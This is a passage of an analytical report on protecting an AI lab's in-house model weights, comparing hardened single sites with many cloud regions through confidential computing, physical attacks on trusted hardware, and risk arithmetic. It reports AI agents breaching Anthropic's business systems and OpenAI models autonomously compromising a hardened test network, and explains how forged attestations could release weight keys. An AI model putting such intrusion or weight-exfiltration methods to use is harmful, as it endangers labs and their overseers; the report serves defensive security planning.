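It is also getting harder to tell when a model has become strong enough for this to matter. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, its strongest in-house model, than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

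### From customer traffic to internal use

The dispute was about copies of Claude that serve customers. The argument about physical access applies fully to internal use too, because a technician can open a server just as easily no matter who is using the model. The confusion over who counts as an insider also applies to internal use.

A model used only in-house doesn't need to run at as many sites as one sold to customers. Anthropic runs Claude in many regions because its customers are there and some need their data to stay in a particular country. Its own staff can use a replica in any location, so even a lab that rents all its machines can keep an in-house model in a few buildings. It can also keep the model off services that sell access to models, such as Amazon's Bedrock.

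A cloud company that sells Claude could have a stronger motive to steal a model that Anthropic never releases, because it can't earn money from that model or study its answers as it can with the Claude models it sells. According to the blog post, Anthropic expected in the August risk report that theft would become more attractive as it closed off other ways of copying a model's abilities, such as training a rival on its outputs. Keeping a model in-house closes off nearly all of these other ways.

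Using only one or two dedicated buildings also makes the broadest definition of an insider practical. The lab could ask the provider for a list of everyone with physical access, insist on vetting them, and treat them all as insiders, whoever employs them. Across dozens of cloud regions, a lab can't realistically know everyone who might touch a server.

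## Running weights on machines whose owner should not read them

Confidential computing aims to protect a lab that rents machines by hiding the weights from the owner's technicians. The fourth premise of the case for a single site is that no technical measure, including this one, makes up for the weaker protection of a partner's cloud.

The fullest public design for AI models is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular). The design has three parties: a company that owns the model, a customer who owns the prompts, and a cloud provider. Each wants its secrets kept from the other two. Internal inference is simpler because the lab owns both the model and the prompts, so it only has to guard against the provider.

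### From encrypted weights to encrypted answers

To run an in-house model on rented accelerators, a lab first encrypts the weights on its own systems and copies the encrypted file to the provider's storage. The storage needs little protection, because the file is useless without its key. The lab has to trust the encryption and its own ability to keep track of readable copies, since one forgotten unencrypted backup would defeat the scheme. A thief could also take the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. Waiting is less useful for a model that will be out of date in a year than for a secret that stays valuable for decades.

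The provider then starts the machine, which loads a program for running the model. During startup, the hardware computes digital fingerprints of that program and the software beneath it, and signs them with a key built into the hardware. The signed fingerprints are the attestation, which shows that a genuine chip is running exactly this software. The lab has to trust that the manufacturer kept the signing keys secret and built hardware that takes the fingerprints correctly.

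Next, the program sends the attestation to a key service, which holds the key to the weights. The key service compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this program can open. The lab has to trust the key service and everyone who can edit its list. Checking attestations properly takes some skill, and VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84% of respondents reported trouble with it. If the lab finds a flaw in an approved program, it also has to remove that version from the list, because otherwise an attacker can start it and receive the key.

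The program now decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the machine that neither its operating system nor the provider's administrators can read. The weights must still move from the host processor, which runs the server, to the accelerators. In the strongest arrangement, they stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, and the host passes along data it can't read. In another, the host decrypts the weights in its own protected area and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so the lab has to trust both chips. The weakest arrangement, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight", attaches an ordinary accelerator to a protected host and sends it the weights unencrypted. In all three, the lab also has to trust the program and every software library inside it, so the design keeps that code to a minimum.

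Finally, engineers' requests and the model's answers are encrypted as they enter and leave the machine. The provider can switch the machine off and see when messages pass and how long they are, but it can't read the messages. The lab has to trust the program to send out only answers. Someone watching the provider's network could not tell an encrypted answer from an encrypted piece of the weights, so a lab that uses confidential computing still needs an egress cap.

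This sequence, like RAND's data center for finished models, suits coding agents better than research on the model itself, because every change to the code that runs alongside the weights needs a new fingerprint and another check that the code leaks nothing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude fine-tuning, training and interpretability research from their design.

### Where to keep the key

A provider that cannot read the weights in memory may still be able to get the key. The design offers three places for the key service:

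| Location | Who might misuse it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service | The provider, or anyone who takes over the lab's cloud administrator account | Leaves the provider able to decrypt the weights |
| A machine the lab controls elsewhere | The lab's own staff, or an intruder on that machine | The lab has to build the service and reach it over an outside network |
| Inside the protected environment that runs the model | Only someone who breaks that environment | Hard to build, because some environments cannot store a key across restarts |

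Most customers would choose the provider's service because it is convenient, but it removes much of the protection against the provider reading the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements as calling for the third option.

For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to start a replica. This is impractical for a public service that adds and removes replicas all day as demand changes, but it could work well for an in-house model, since a lab might start a few hundred replicas when a new version is ready and then leave them running for weeks.

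### What the accelerators of late 2026 protect

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treated the accelerator as a single device and left the links between accelerators out of scope. But a two-terabyte model needs at least ten accelerators, and the links between them carry the model's intermediate results and may also carry weights while a replica is loading.

Nvidia has since extended its protection to the links. Blackwell, the generation used in most of the newest Nvidia sites, encrypts them in servers of up to eight GPUs, according to Nvidia. The next generation, Rubin, comes in racks, and Nvidia describes each rack as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the connections among them. Those racks reached production around the middle of 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. The 72-accelerator replica in the earlier capacity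 example would fit in one such rack.

| Accelerator | Memory | Links between chips | Host processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | Closed to the host, readable inside the chip | Encrypted in eight-GPU servers | Lab must trust it |
| Nvidia Rubin, 72-GPU rack | Closed to everything outside the rack's security domain | Encrypted across the rack | Inside the security domain, so lab must trust it |
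| Google TPU | Protected environment depends on an AMD host | Encrypted between protected machines, with little public about individual chips | Lab must trust it |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's Nitro hardware keeps operators out, with little public about the chip's own memory | Amazon has announced secure links, with few details | Lab must trust Nitro |

The protection slows the accelerators only slightly. Nvidia puts performance at up to 98% of normal, so a lab would lose the work of at least about 400 of the 20,000 accelerators that the capacity example reserved for internal use.

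In October 2026 Nvidia began offering Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing for labs that rent from other companies. Jiemian News, a Chinese outlet, reported that it gives the lab whole dedicated servers and lets it manage the software on them, so none of the provider's software runs beneath the lab's. Nvidia also extended confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks at the same time. OpenAI's campus at Abilene uses GB200 chips of that family, so the option may be new there. Microsoft and Nscale, both suppliers to Anthropic, support Nvidia's confidential computing, and Tech Edition also lists SpaceXAI. Neither outlet mentions Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, but neither claims its list is complete.

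In November 2025, Google launched Private AI Compute, a service that processes people's personal data on its TPUs. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported that the service depends on an AMD-based protected environment, runs only attested software and blocks administrator access. A newsletter by elsiejang1, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, says TPUs do not yet support confidential computing themselves. Both accounts can be true if the AMD host supplies most of the protection. Google has also extended its own security hardware, Titanium, to TPUs, according to InfoQ (2025). A lab that rents TPUs would rely on Google to run the building and to design the hardware meant to stop Google from reading the lab's weights.

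Amazon's customers are in a similar position. Amazon says its Nitro hardware gives its own operators no way into a customer's machine, and it promises this in its service terms. The claim is hard for outsiders to check, although the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed it in 2023. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned an encrypted path into its Trainium2 accelerators, but it has published much less than Nvidia about what those chips protect. This gap in the public evidence matters because Anthropic's largest dedicated campus, New Carlisle, runs on Trainium2.

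### Apple's example

Apple already uses confidential computing on machines owned by a competitor. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, June 2026) describes how Apple runs part of its private AI service on Google's cloud. The setup uses Intel host processors with protected environments, Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and Google's Titan chips, which check how each machine starts. Apple and Google also published the code for the underlying software so that outsiders can inspect it.

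The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts with about 70% confidence that OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It argues that these services also protect the model, because stealing the weights would require breaking the same protections that guard users' messages.

Someone who breaks into one rack of a private AI service gets only the messages that pass through it, a tiny share of the total, while someone who breaks into one rack that holds a replica of the model gets the whole model. A defense that costs an attacker $100,000 per rack would make mass spying on users prohibitively expensive but do little to deter someone who wanted the weights. Apple's willingness to use Google's machines is therefore good evidence that the method works at scale, but much weaker evidence that it is strong enough to protect a lab's best model.

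### What the SL5 draft still finds missing

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard in March 2026, when Blackwell was the latest GPU generation in wide use. Blackwell relies on a protected environment on the host processor to keep other software out of the GPU's memory and to verify code. The draft requires an accelerator that can block access by the host on its own, even when an attacker fully controls the host. The accelerator must also have a separate internal key store and an identity fixed during manufacture.

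Rubin closes part of the gap by encrypting links across the whole rack. But its host processors are inside the security domain, so the lab still has to trust them. Nvidia also makes the host processors in the 72-GPU rack, so the lab has fewer companies to trust, but a mistake by Nvidia would do more damage.

Thiergart and colleagues also worry that approved operations that are harmless individually could be combined to move weights out of the accelerator. They suggest that the accelerator enforce an approved order of operations, or that the lab merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify those. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, checks the order and also removes the need to trust the host processor. No vendor is known to sell an accelerator that meets all the requirements, and new security features take years to reach a chip, so a lab that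 wants them by 2028 has to be negotiating already.

The last gap is that vendors' threat models, the lists of attacks their products should withstand, generally exclude physical attacks. A provider's technician is close enough to the machines to attempt one.

### Physical attacks in 2025

Three studies published in the fall of 2025 showed how much this exclusion matters. In each, academic researchers with physical access and cheap equipment defeated protected environments that encrypt their memory on server processors from Intel or AMD. KU Leuven in Belgium and the universities of Birmingham and Durham published Battering RAM. Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, and then TEE.fail with the company Synkhronix.

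| Work | Processors affected | Server memory | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD | DDR4, the older generation | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD | DDR5, the current generation | Under $1,000 |

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical controls in the data center reduce the risk to its GPUs.

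Neither group read weights out of an accelerator. TEE.fail still matters for model weights because the researchers extracted keys that host processors use to sign attestations, and showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A key service that accepts the false attestation will release the key to the weights, so the thief doesn't have to open a GPU.

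A lab can make theft harder by recording the identity of every machine it installs and having the key service refuse all others. A thief would then need a signing key from one of the lab's own machines, rather than from a server bought second-hand. Keeping such a list is easy for a model that runs in two or three dedicated buildings.

It's unclear how well Rubin would withstand a physical attack. VentureBeat reports that the 72-GPU rack encrypts every connection among its chips, but the Intel and AMD processors encrypted their memory too, so encryption alone doesn't show that a machine can withstand such an attack. Google goes further than the other vendors and claims that Private AI Compute resists physical theft of data. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* says the company's custom circuit boards help against physical attacks. The boards may well help, but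 the service also depends on AMD's protected environment, and AMD makes no such claim for it.

### Claude inside a customer's building

On December 2, 2026, Amazon and Anthropic extended their trust in this kind of protection to customers' own data centers. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the offer. Amazon installs machines with Trainium or Nvidia chips to run Claude, and operates them much like a private cloud region. The customer supplies the building, power and network connection. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early customer.

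According to the announcement, prompts stay inside the customer's perimeter, and a new version of Nitro gives "zero operator access", so neither Amazon nor Anthropic can read them. The announcement does not explain what protects Claude's weights from the customer.

Nitro presumably provides most of that protection, since hardware that keeps Amazon's administrators out of a machine's memory should keep a bank's administrators out too. Amazon also runs the control plane, which should stop the bank from installing its own software under the model. However, protection against someone who opens a server depends on the bank's guards and locks, and on whatever tamper protection Amazon has built into the machines. Banks guard their data centers well by commercial standards, but Akbank did not design its building to stop a foreign state from stealing Claude's weights.

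Other companies make similar offers. Nvidia reports that SpaceXAI and Dell use its confidential computing on Blackwell to protect model weights on customers' premises, a more explicit claim than any in Amazon's announcement. Google is previewing Gemini on Blackwell at customers' sites, but for that offer Nvidia mentions protecting only prompts and fine-tuning data.

Anthropic's offer covers Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. Anthropic already sells all of these models widely, and it evidently finds the protection good enough for them, at least with customers it has chosen. Nothing suggests that it would place an unreleased model like Model 2 in a bank.

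### A remote intruder in the control plane

A remote hacker who takes over an administrator's account at an ordinary cloud provider might be able to copy a running machine's memory or insert new software underneath the model. Confidential computing was invented for this kind of attack. It makes the memory unreadable from outside, and the key service does not release the key to altered software, because its fingerprint is wrong. If the hacker orders a new replica at a poorly guarded site, the model file sent there stays encrypted.

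This works only if the key service is out of the provider's reach and the protected environment has no serious flaws. Outsiders have trouble looking for such flaws. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) tested what it could on Nvidia's GPUs, but only one component was open source, and the researchers had to infer how some of the others worked. A related 2026 study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, concluded that the system secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". Weights are bulk data, so this is moderately good news for labs. The researchers reported both sets of findings to Nvidia.

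A lab that sets everything up correctly can reasonably expect to keep out most remote intruders, including many who work for states. A state may have saved an undisclosed flaw for a top-priority operation, but an intruder who previously needed only one stolen account would now need such a flaw as well.

### A technician in the building

A technician who steals a disk gets an encrypted file. One who takes home a failed server normally gets no readable weights either, because accelerator memory loses its contents without power. A technician who logs in with the provider's maintenance tools is in the same position as the remote intruder. Confidential computing therefore stops the casual thefts that make routine repairs risky.

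Confidential computing does not reliably stop a technician with expert help and uninterrupted time beside a running machine. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, designed its protected service to withstand a dishonest insider at the cloud provider, and its *Security Model* lists "deep physical access", such as probing a chip, as a remaining risk. But the 2025 attacks required far less than probing a chip, and one of them, TEE.fail, defeated the same families of Intel and AMD protection that Cohere's service relies on.

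Against this technician, the lab depends on escorts, cameras, tamper seals and a second person in the room. A hardened site has more of these facility controls. Confidential computing makes them more effective because guards don't have to worry about every repair and can concentrate on anyone who attaches equipment to a live server or spends too long behind a rack.

### A state with months of access

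A state can buy the same accelerators and practice on them for as long as it likes before attacking the lab's. It can also tamper with parts before they reach the building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the American policy institute IAPS that drew on 21 security experts, judged that AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's power use or radio emissions. Vendors keep their designs secret, so independent researchers struggle to find the weaknesses first, but a well-funded intelligence service can steal the designs or recruit someone who worked on them.

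The industry group that defines confidential computing, quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to make an attack by a machine's owner not "economically or logically viable", rather than impossible. That goal is sensible for hospital records or bank transactions, but a state that would spend up to $1 billion on an operation, the scale in the SL5 draft, can afford attacks that make no economic sense for anyone else.

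Confidential computing only delays such a state, and nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. A few months might be enough if the lab replaces its best model twice a year and inspects its machines often. But the same protected chips would add the same delay at a hardened site, where the state would first have to get someone into the room. So the fourth premise holds for this attacker, and probably for the well-equipped technician. It is much weaker for remote intruders, who can attack from anywhere and are the threat a lab will face most often.

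## What each additional site costs in protection

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a lab that runs its model in more places gives the thief more places to try. The fifth premise is that each added site materially raises the risk of theft. How true this is depends on what the lab adds, because a new rack, a new building, a new cloud company and a new kind of chip bring different dangers.

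### Replicas, buildings, providers and chips

Suppose a lab goes from 20 replicas to 200 in the same building. It now has ten times as many copies of the weights, but the guards, doors and administrators are the same. An intruder who can reach one rack can probably reach the others, and needs only one copy. Most of the added risk comes from maintenance. More chips break, so technicians visit more often and more discarded parts leave the building.

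A second building adds much more. NIST's 2026 draft covers the computing environment, but NIST says a data center also has to secure its perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff. A lab has to secure nearly all of these again at each new site. If two cleared employees have to be present around the clock, as under the SL5 draft's rule for red zones, the lab must fill 2 × 168 = 336 hours a week, which takes at least nine people working 40 hours each. Twenty buildings would need at least 180 people.

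Even a minor contractor can give attackers a way in. The 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, one of RAND's examples, began with a refrigeration contractor's account.

Each new provider adds another company's administrators, control plane and suppliers to those the lab must trust. IAPS counts weaknesses that several vendors share responsibility for among the most urgent to fix. This is plausible, because each vendor can assume that another has dealt with the problem.

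A new kind of chip needs its own firmware, drivers and serving software, all of which run close to the weights. It often comes with a new provider, because Amazon supplies Trainium and Google supplies most TPUs.

| What the lab adds | People | Entrances | Suppliers | Software versions | Weight transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas in the same building | More repair visits | None | None | None | Only inside the building |
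| A building with the same provider | Guards, technicians, local contractors | Doors, network lines, power and cooling controls | A few local ones | Usually none | One per model version |
| A provider | Its administrators as well | Its control plane as well | Its whole supply chain | Its low-level software | One per model version and site |
| A kind of chip | Engineers who know it | Its management tools | The chip's maker and that maker's suppliers | Firmware, drivers and serving software | Often a converted copy of the weights |

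A lab that updates its in-house model once a month and runs it only where it trains never has to send the weights elsewhere. If it runs the model at 20 sites, including the training site, it has to send them out 19 × 12 = 228 times a year. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security, and that no more than 20 people be able to make one. With 228 requests a year, the executive may well start approving them without reading them.

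### RAND's advice on copies

RAND's advice to gather copies of the weights onto a few closely watched systems starts at SL2 because many other protections depend on it. A lab can't log access to or delete a copy it doesn't know about. At this level, RAND is worried about ordinary carelessness, such as a researcher who copies the weights to another server for an experiment and forgets them there.

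The advice gets stricter at SL3. The lab keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers can no longer make extra copies themselves. If those locations are in a cloud, RAND wants a network reserved for sensitive data, such as GovCloud, which Amazon built for government work. It also wants machines that no other organization uses, and guards who work for the lab or a high-end security firm rather than for the building's owner. Any supplier whose staff or code could reach the weights needs security as good as the lab's own, so each new provider requires another long investigation.

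RAND's other reason is that one poorly guarded copy defeats the protection of all the others. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to break, and Dowd meant that if it is large enough, somebody will eventually find a bug.

Fewer sites also make it easier to limit the number of people with access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of authorized people to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

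RAND accepts separate copies for training, research and production, so its advice doesn't limit a lab to one site. The advice fits a lab that keeps an in-house model in two or three dedicated buildings about as well as a lab that uses one. It is much harder to reconcile with running the model in dozens of ordinary cloud regions.

### How the risks add up

Let *p* be the chance that someone steals the weights from a given site within a year. The lab keeps its weights only if every site holds. If the sites fail independently, the chance of a theft from at least one of *n* sites is

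1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, one site gives a risk of 2% and twenty sites give 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

The 2% figure is illustrative, and nobody outside the labs has the data to estimate the real figure. IAPS notes that most AI companies do not have to report breaches, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant one in 2023.

The 33% is too high in any case, because real sites do not fail independently. They share the lab's engineers, its scheduler, its serving software and often a provider. Suppose that, of the 2%, 1.5% is the chance of a failure that exposes every site at once and 0.5% is the chance of a purely local one. The common failure then counts once, however many sites there are:

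1 − (1 − 0.015) × (1 − 0.005)²⁰ = about 11%

That is a third of the earlier figure but still more than five times the risk of a single site.

The common part covers failures at the lab and failures at a provider. A thief who takes over an engineer's account may be able to reach the weights at any provider, but one who takes over Google's control plane cannot reach machines at Amazon. The table therefore splits the common 1.5% into 0.5% for failures at the lab and 1% for failures at each provider, and keeps 0.5% for each building.

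| Arrangement | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One building | 2.0% |
| Two buildings, one provider | 2.5% |
| Two buildings, two providers | 3.5% |
| Twenty buildings, one provider | 10.9% |
| Twenty buildings, four providers | 13.5% |

A second building with the same provider adds half a percentage point of risk, while one with a new provider adds one and a half, because the lab is then exposed to everything that could go wrong across that company. So a lab that already trusts Amazon with its weights takes on fairly little extra risk by using a second Amazon building, provided Amazon runs both in the same way. The two can differ if, for example, local contractors guard the new site or it is in another country. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centers outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable.

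These examples also assume that all the buildings are equally safe. Suppose a lab has nine excellent sites with a 0.1% risk each and one poor site with a 5% risk, all independent. The total risk is 5.9%. Halving the risk at all nine good sites lowers the total only to 5.4%, while halving it at the poor site lowers the total to 3.4%, and closing that site lowers it to 0.9%. The whole arrangement is therefore about as secure as its weakest site, and money spent on a hardened site is largely wasted while a much weaker one holds the same weights.

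Each additional site gives a patient attacker another chance to find a weak one before attacking. If each site independently has a 5% chance of a serious gap the lab has missed, the chance that at least one of twenty sites has one is 64%. Searching for these gaps also takes less effort than it used to. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about attackers who use AI agents to probe many internet-facing services in quick succession. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses.

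The fifth premise therefore holds for a new provider and for any site that is less secure than the rest. A second dedicated building that the same provider guards equally well adds a small risk, which a lab could reasonably accept if the building solved a serious shortage of capacity.

### Links between sites

Sites have to exchange data, and a spy can tap a long cable anywhere along its route. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for at least two encryptors in series on every link between facilities. An encryptor is a box that scrambles everything leaving a building so that only a matching box at the other end can read it. The two must come from different makers, so that a flaw in one maker's firmware leaves the other layer intact. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, calls this the Rule of Two.

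Using two different encryptors improves protection because an attacker has to defeat both. Using two kinds of accelerator at two sites weakens it, since defeating either one is enough. Even with encryptors, variety adds some risk, because staff who run two unfamiliar products are more likely to set one up wrongly.

Thiergart and colleagues have doubts about long-distance lines, even those with several certified encryptors. They ask for encryptors that meet a demanding civilian standard. The NSA certifies stronger ones, but only the government and its contractors can get them, and their draft doesn't settle whether the civilian ones are good enough. The draft also requires physical protection for cables that carry traffic outside a weight enclave's secured area, even though the traffic is encrypted.

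Two encryptors from different makers can still use the same algorithm. This became a more serious worry on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they affect every product that uses these methods. If both encryptors on a link use an affected method, they could fail together despite the Rule of Two.

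The announcement does not show that any particular link is unsafe, because the companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. But a lab defending itself against a state has less reason to be reassured than the public does, and the companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

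Most encrypted links use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over an open line, then use a faster symmetric method to encrypt the data with that key. The weaknesses are probably in the public-key methods, because the remedy that Anthropic and OpenAI support is a faster switch to the post-quantum standards, which replace those methods. Nobody has confirmed where the weaknesses are. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the NSA told operators of national security systems on December 2 to list the public-key algorithms they use and to deal with equipment they cannot update.

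Press coverage tied that advice to other research by Anthropic on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency has since confirmed that the newly found threat is separate and affects algorithms now in use. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that, against the standards, the new lattice attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. A lab therefore has no good reason to delay the switch.

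The number of sites matters because spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported that the NSA warned adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. A lab that sends its weights over a network to 19 other sites gives spies 19 chances to record the whole model. If they later break the key exchange, they can read the weights, unless the lab also encrypted the file with a key it never sent over the network. Under the SL5 draft, the weights travel on encrypted drives and the links carry mostly text, so a decrypted recording would expose prompts, answers and research secrets. Those losses are also serious, and a good research idea, unlike the weights of an old model, may still be useful years later.

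A lab with two or three sites can avoid much of this problem by having trusted employees carry symmetric keys between buildings, so that the link's secrecy doesn't depend on public-key methods, but carrying keys becomes tedious with twenty sites. A lab can also use algorithms based on different mathematics in its two encryptors. CIRG recommends such combinations, and designs that let users replace an algorithm quickly. But the SL5 draft calls for certified encryptors, and CIRG is still urging NIST to standardize more alternatives.

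Encryptors are at least replaceable. Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to check the signature on their firmware with keys the manufacturer builds into the chip. If the signature method proved to be one of the weak ones, a lab might have to replace the chips. The lab would face that problem as much in its hardened site as in a cloud, so it is part of the risk common to both.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier. They previously expected the move to take several years.

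### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In the best-documented security failure across a whole cloud provider, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations in the spring of 2023, including the US State and Commerce departments. The key let them forge the digital passes that Microsoft's servers use to identify users. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it work on business and government mailboxes too.

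In an April 2024 review, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study major breaches, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. At the time of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The State Department had noticed the break-in before Microsoft did, with the help of detailed logs that it paid extra for.

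The customers could have done little to protect themselves, which is worrying for a lab that rents machines. The forged passes worked wherever Microsoft's systems accepted them, so a customer gained nothing by keeping its mailboxes in a well-guarded building. The 1% for each provider in the table represents this kind of failure. But the hackers took email, and nothing in the public record indicates that the key would have given access to the memory of a rented accelerator.

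Since then, Microsoft has given more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge, moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware, and automated their replacement. It would be unfair to judge its data centers in 2026 by a key from 2016. However, the government dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, and few other bodies could have written such a frank account of a cloud company's mistakes.

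### Trouble at the labs themselves

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside testers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

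The agents broke in by exploiting a supplier of office software. A lab needs such suppliers even if it keeps all its weights in one secured facility, so the number of data centers didn't matter here. The agents got into the business systems but not to the weights, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that Anthropic keeps the two apart. But nobody has said whether they tried to reach the weights, so the episode is poor evidence of how well that separation would withstand a real attack.

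Also in October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the lab's own employee was spying inside its own offices, with no cloud company involved.

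A recorder can capture executives discussing how the next model works, though it can't capture terabytes of weights. RAND considers knowledge of how a model works harder to protect than its weights, and a hardened data center does little to protect conversations in a conference room. Both October cases are examples of risk from the lab itself, which stays the same however many sites the lab uses.

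### Hackers for $168

A state's supply of skilled people once limited how many sites it could attack, but that limit is disappearing. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or programs practice attacks. The two OpenAI models took over this one without human help in every run that finished, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

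The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did.

The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real lab has people and programs looking for intruders, and OpenAI restricts who can use these abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company had already classed Astra's hacking ability as "critical" in September and planned to limit the strongest capabilities at first to trusted testers. So $168 is probably too low an estimate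 for breaking into Amazon. But even at a thousand times that price, or $168,000 per site, a state could attack every site a lab uses instead of picking the most promising one.

Easier attacks also increase the risk that all sites share. If a model finds a new flaw in software that a provider runs everywhere, attackers can exploit that flaw at all twenty sites. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws first, which is one reason to keep the software near the weights small enough to check thoroughly.

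This result also widens the gap in protection between a hardened site and an ordinary cloud region. Nobody can attack an air-gapped enclave directly over the internet, so an AI hacker would first need a person or a tampered part inside. A cloud company must manage its machines remotely, and an intruder can try to use the same connections.

### The case for several sites

Thiergart and colleagues want to keep a lab's models available and unaltered as well as secret, because a hostile state that can't steal a model may try to stop the work instead. If a lab does its most important research at a single site, a fire, a long power failure or sabotage there could halt that research.

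Adding sites raises the risk of theft but lowers the risk of a total outage, because a thief needs to breach only one site, while the lab loses all its capacity only if every site goes down. If each site has a 2% yearly chance of theft and a separate 2% chance of a long outage, using two independent sites instead of one raises the risk of theft to about 4% and lowers the risk of a total outage to 0.04%.

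Both effects are smaller when the sites share causes of failure. If 1.5% of each risk is common to both sites and 0.5% is local, a second site raises the risk of theft only from 2% to 2.5% and lowers the risk of a total outage only from 2% to 1.5%. A second building on the same campus, with the same provider and power line, is therefore a fairly safe place for another copy of the weights but a fairly poor backup. Using a distant building with a different provider improves the backup but also increases the risk of theft.

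A lab can keep most of the benefit of a second site without running the model at both sites all year. It could store an encrypted copy of the weights at the second site, keep the key elsewhere, and use the site for weaker models until an emergency. Before then, a spy at the second site couldn't read the strongest model's weights. This is practical for internal use because a lab's own engineers can wait a few hours for access, whereas paying customers might leave.

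A hardened site may have more frequent and longer outages than an ordinary one. RAND's SL5 measures bar staff from connecting outside equipment to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Thiergart and colleagues want encryptors that block all traffic when they fail, but have not settled how to provide spares. One failed encryptor could cut off a whole office from the model.

The other objection is that a hyperscaler may be better at security than an AI lab. RAND prefers large, trusted platforms for small and medium-sized organizations. It expects only extremely well-resourced organizations to gain from adding their own measures, and says even those should build on established systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now have enough money to be in that group, but they lack the cloud companies' long experience.

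The skill of the people who run a site can easily matter more than the number of sites. Suppose a lab's first self-built site has a 4% yearly risk of theft, while a provider's buildings have the 1.5% common risk and 0.5% local risk used above. With one of the provider's buildings, the yearly risk would be about 2%, half that of the lab's own site. With five, it would be 3.9%, still slightly lower than the lab's.

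But a provider that can protect five buildings well can protect one at least as well, and using only one would carry a risk of 2%. The hyperscaler's skill is a reason to let it guard the lab's weights, perhaps in a building set aside for them. If the lab spreads the weights over many regions, it loses much of that added protection.

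## Arrangements between one site and many cloud regions

A lab has at least five ways to run an in-house model that fall between a single hardened site and dozens of shared cloud regions. They differ mainly in who can access the machines and who runs the control plane.

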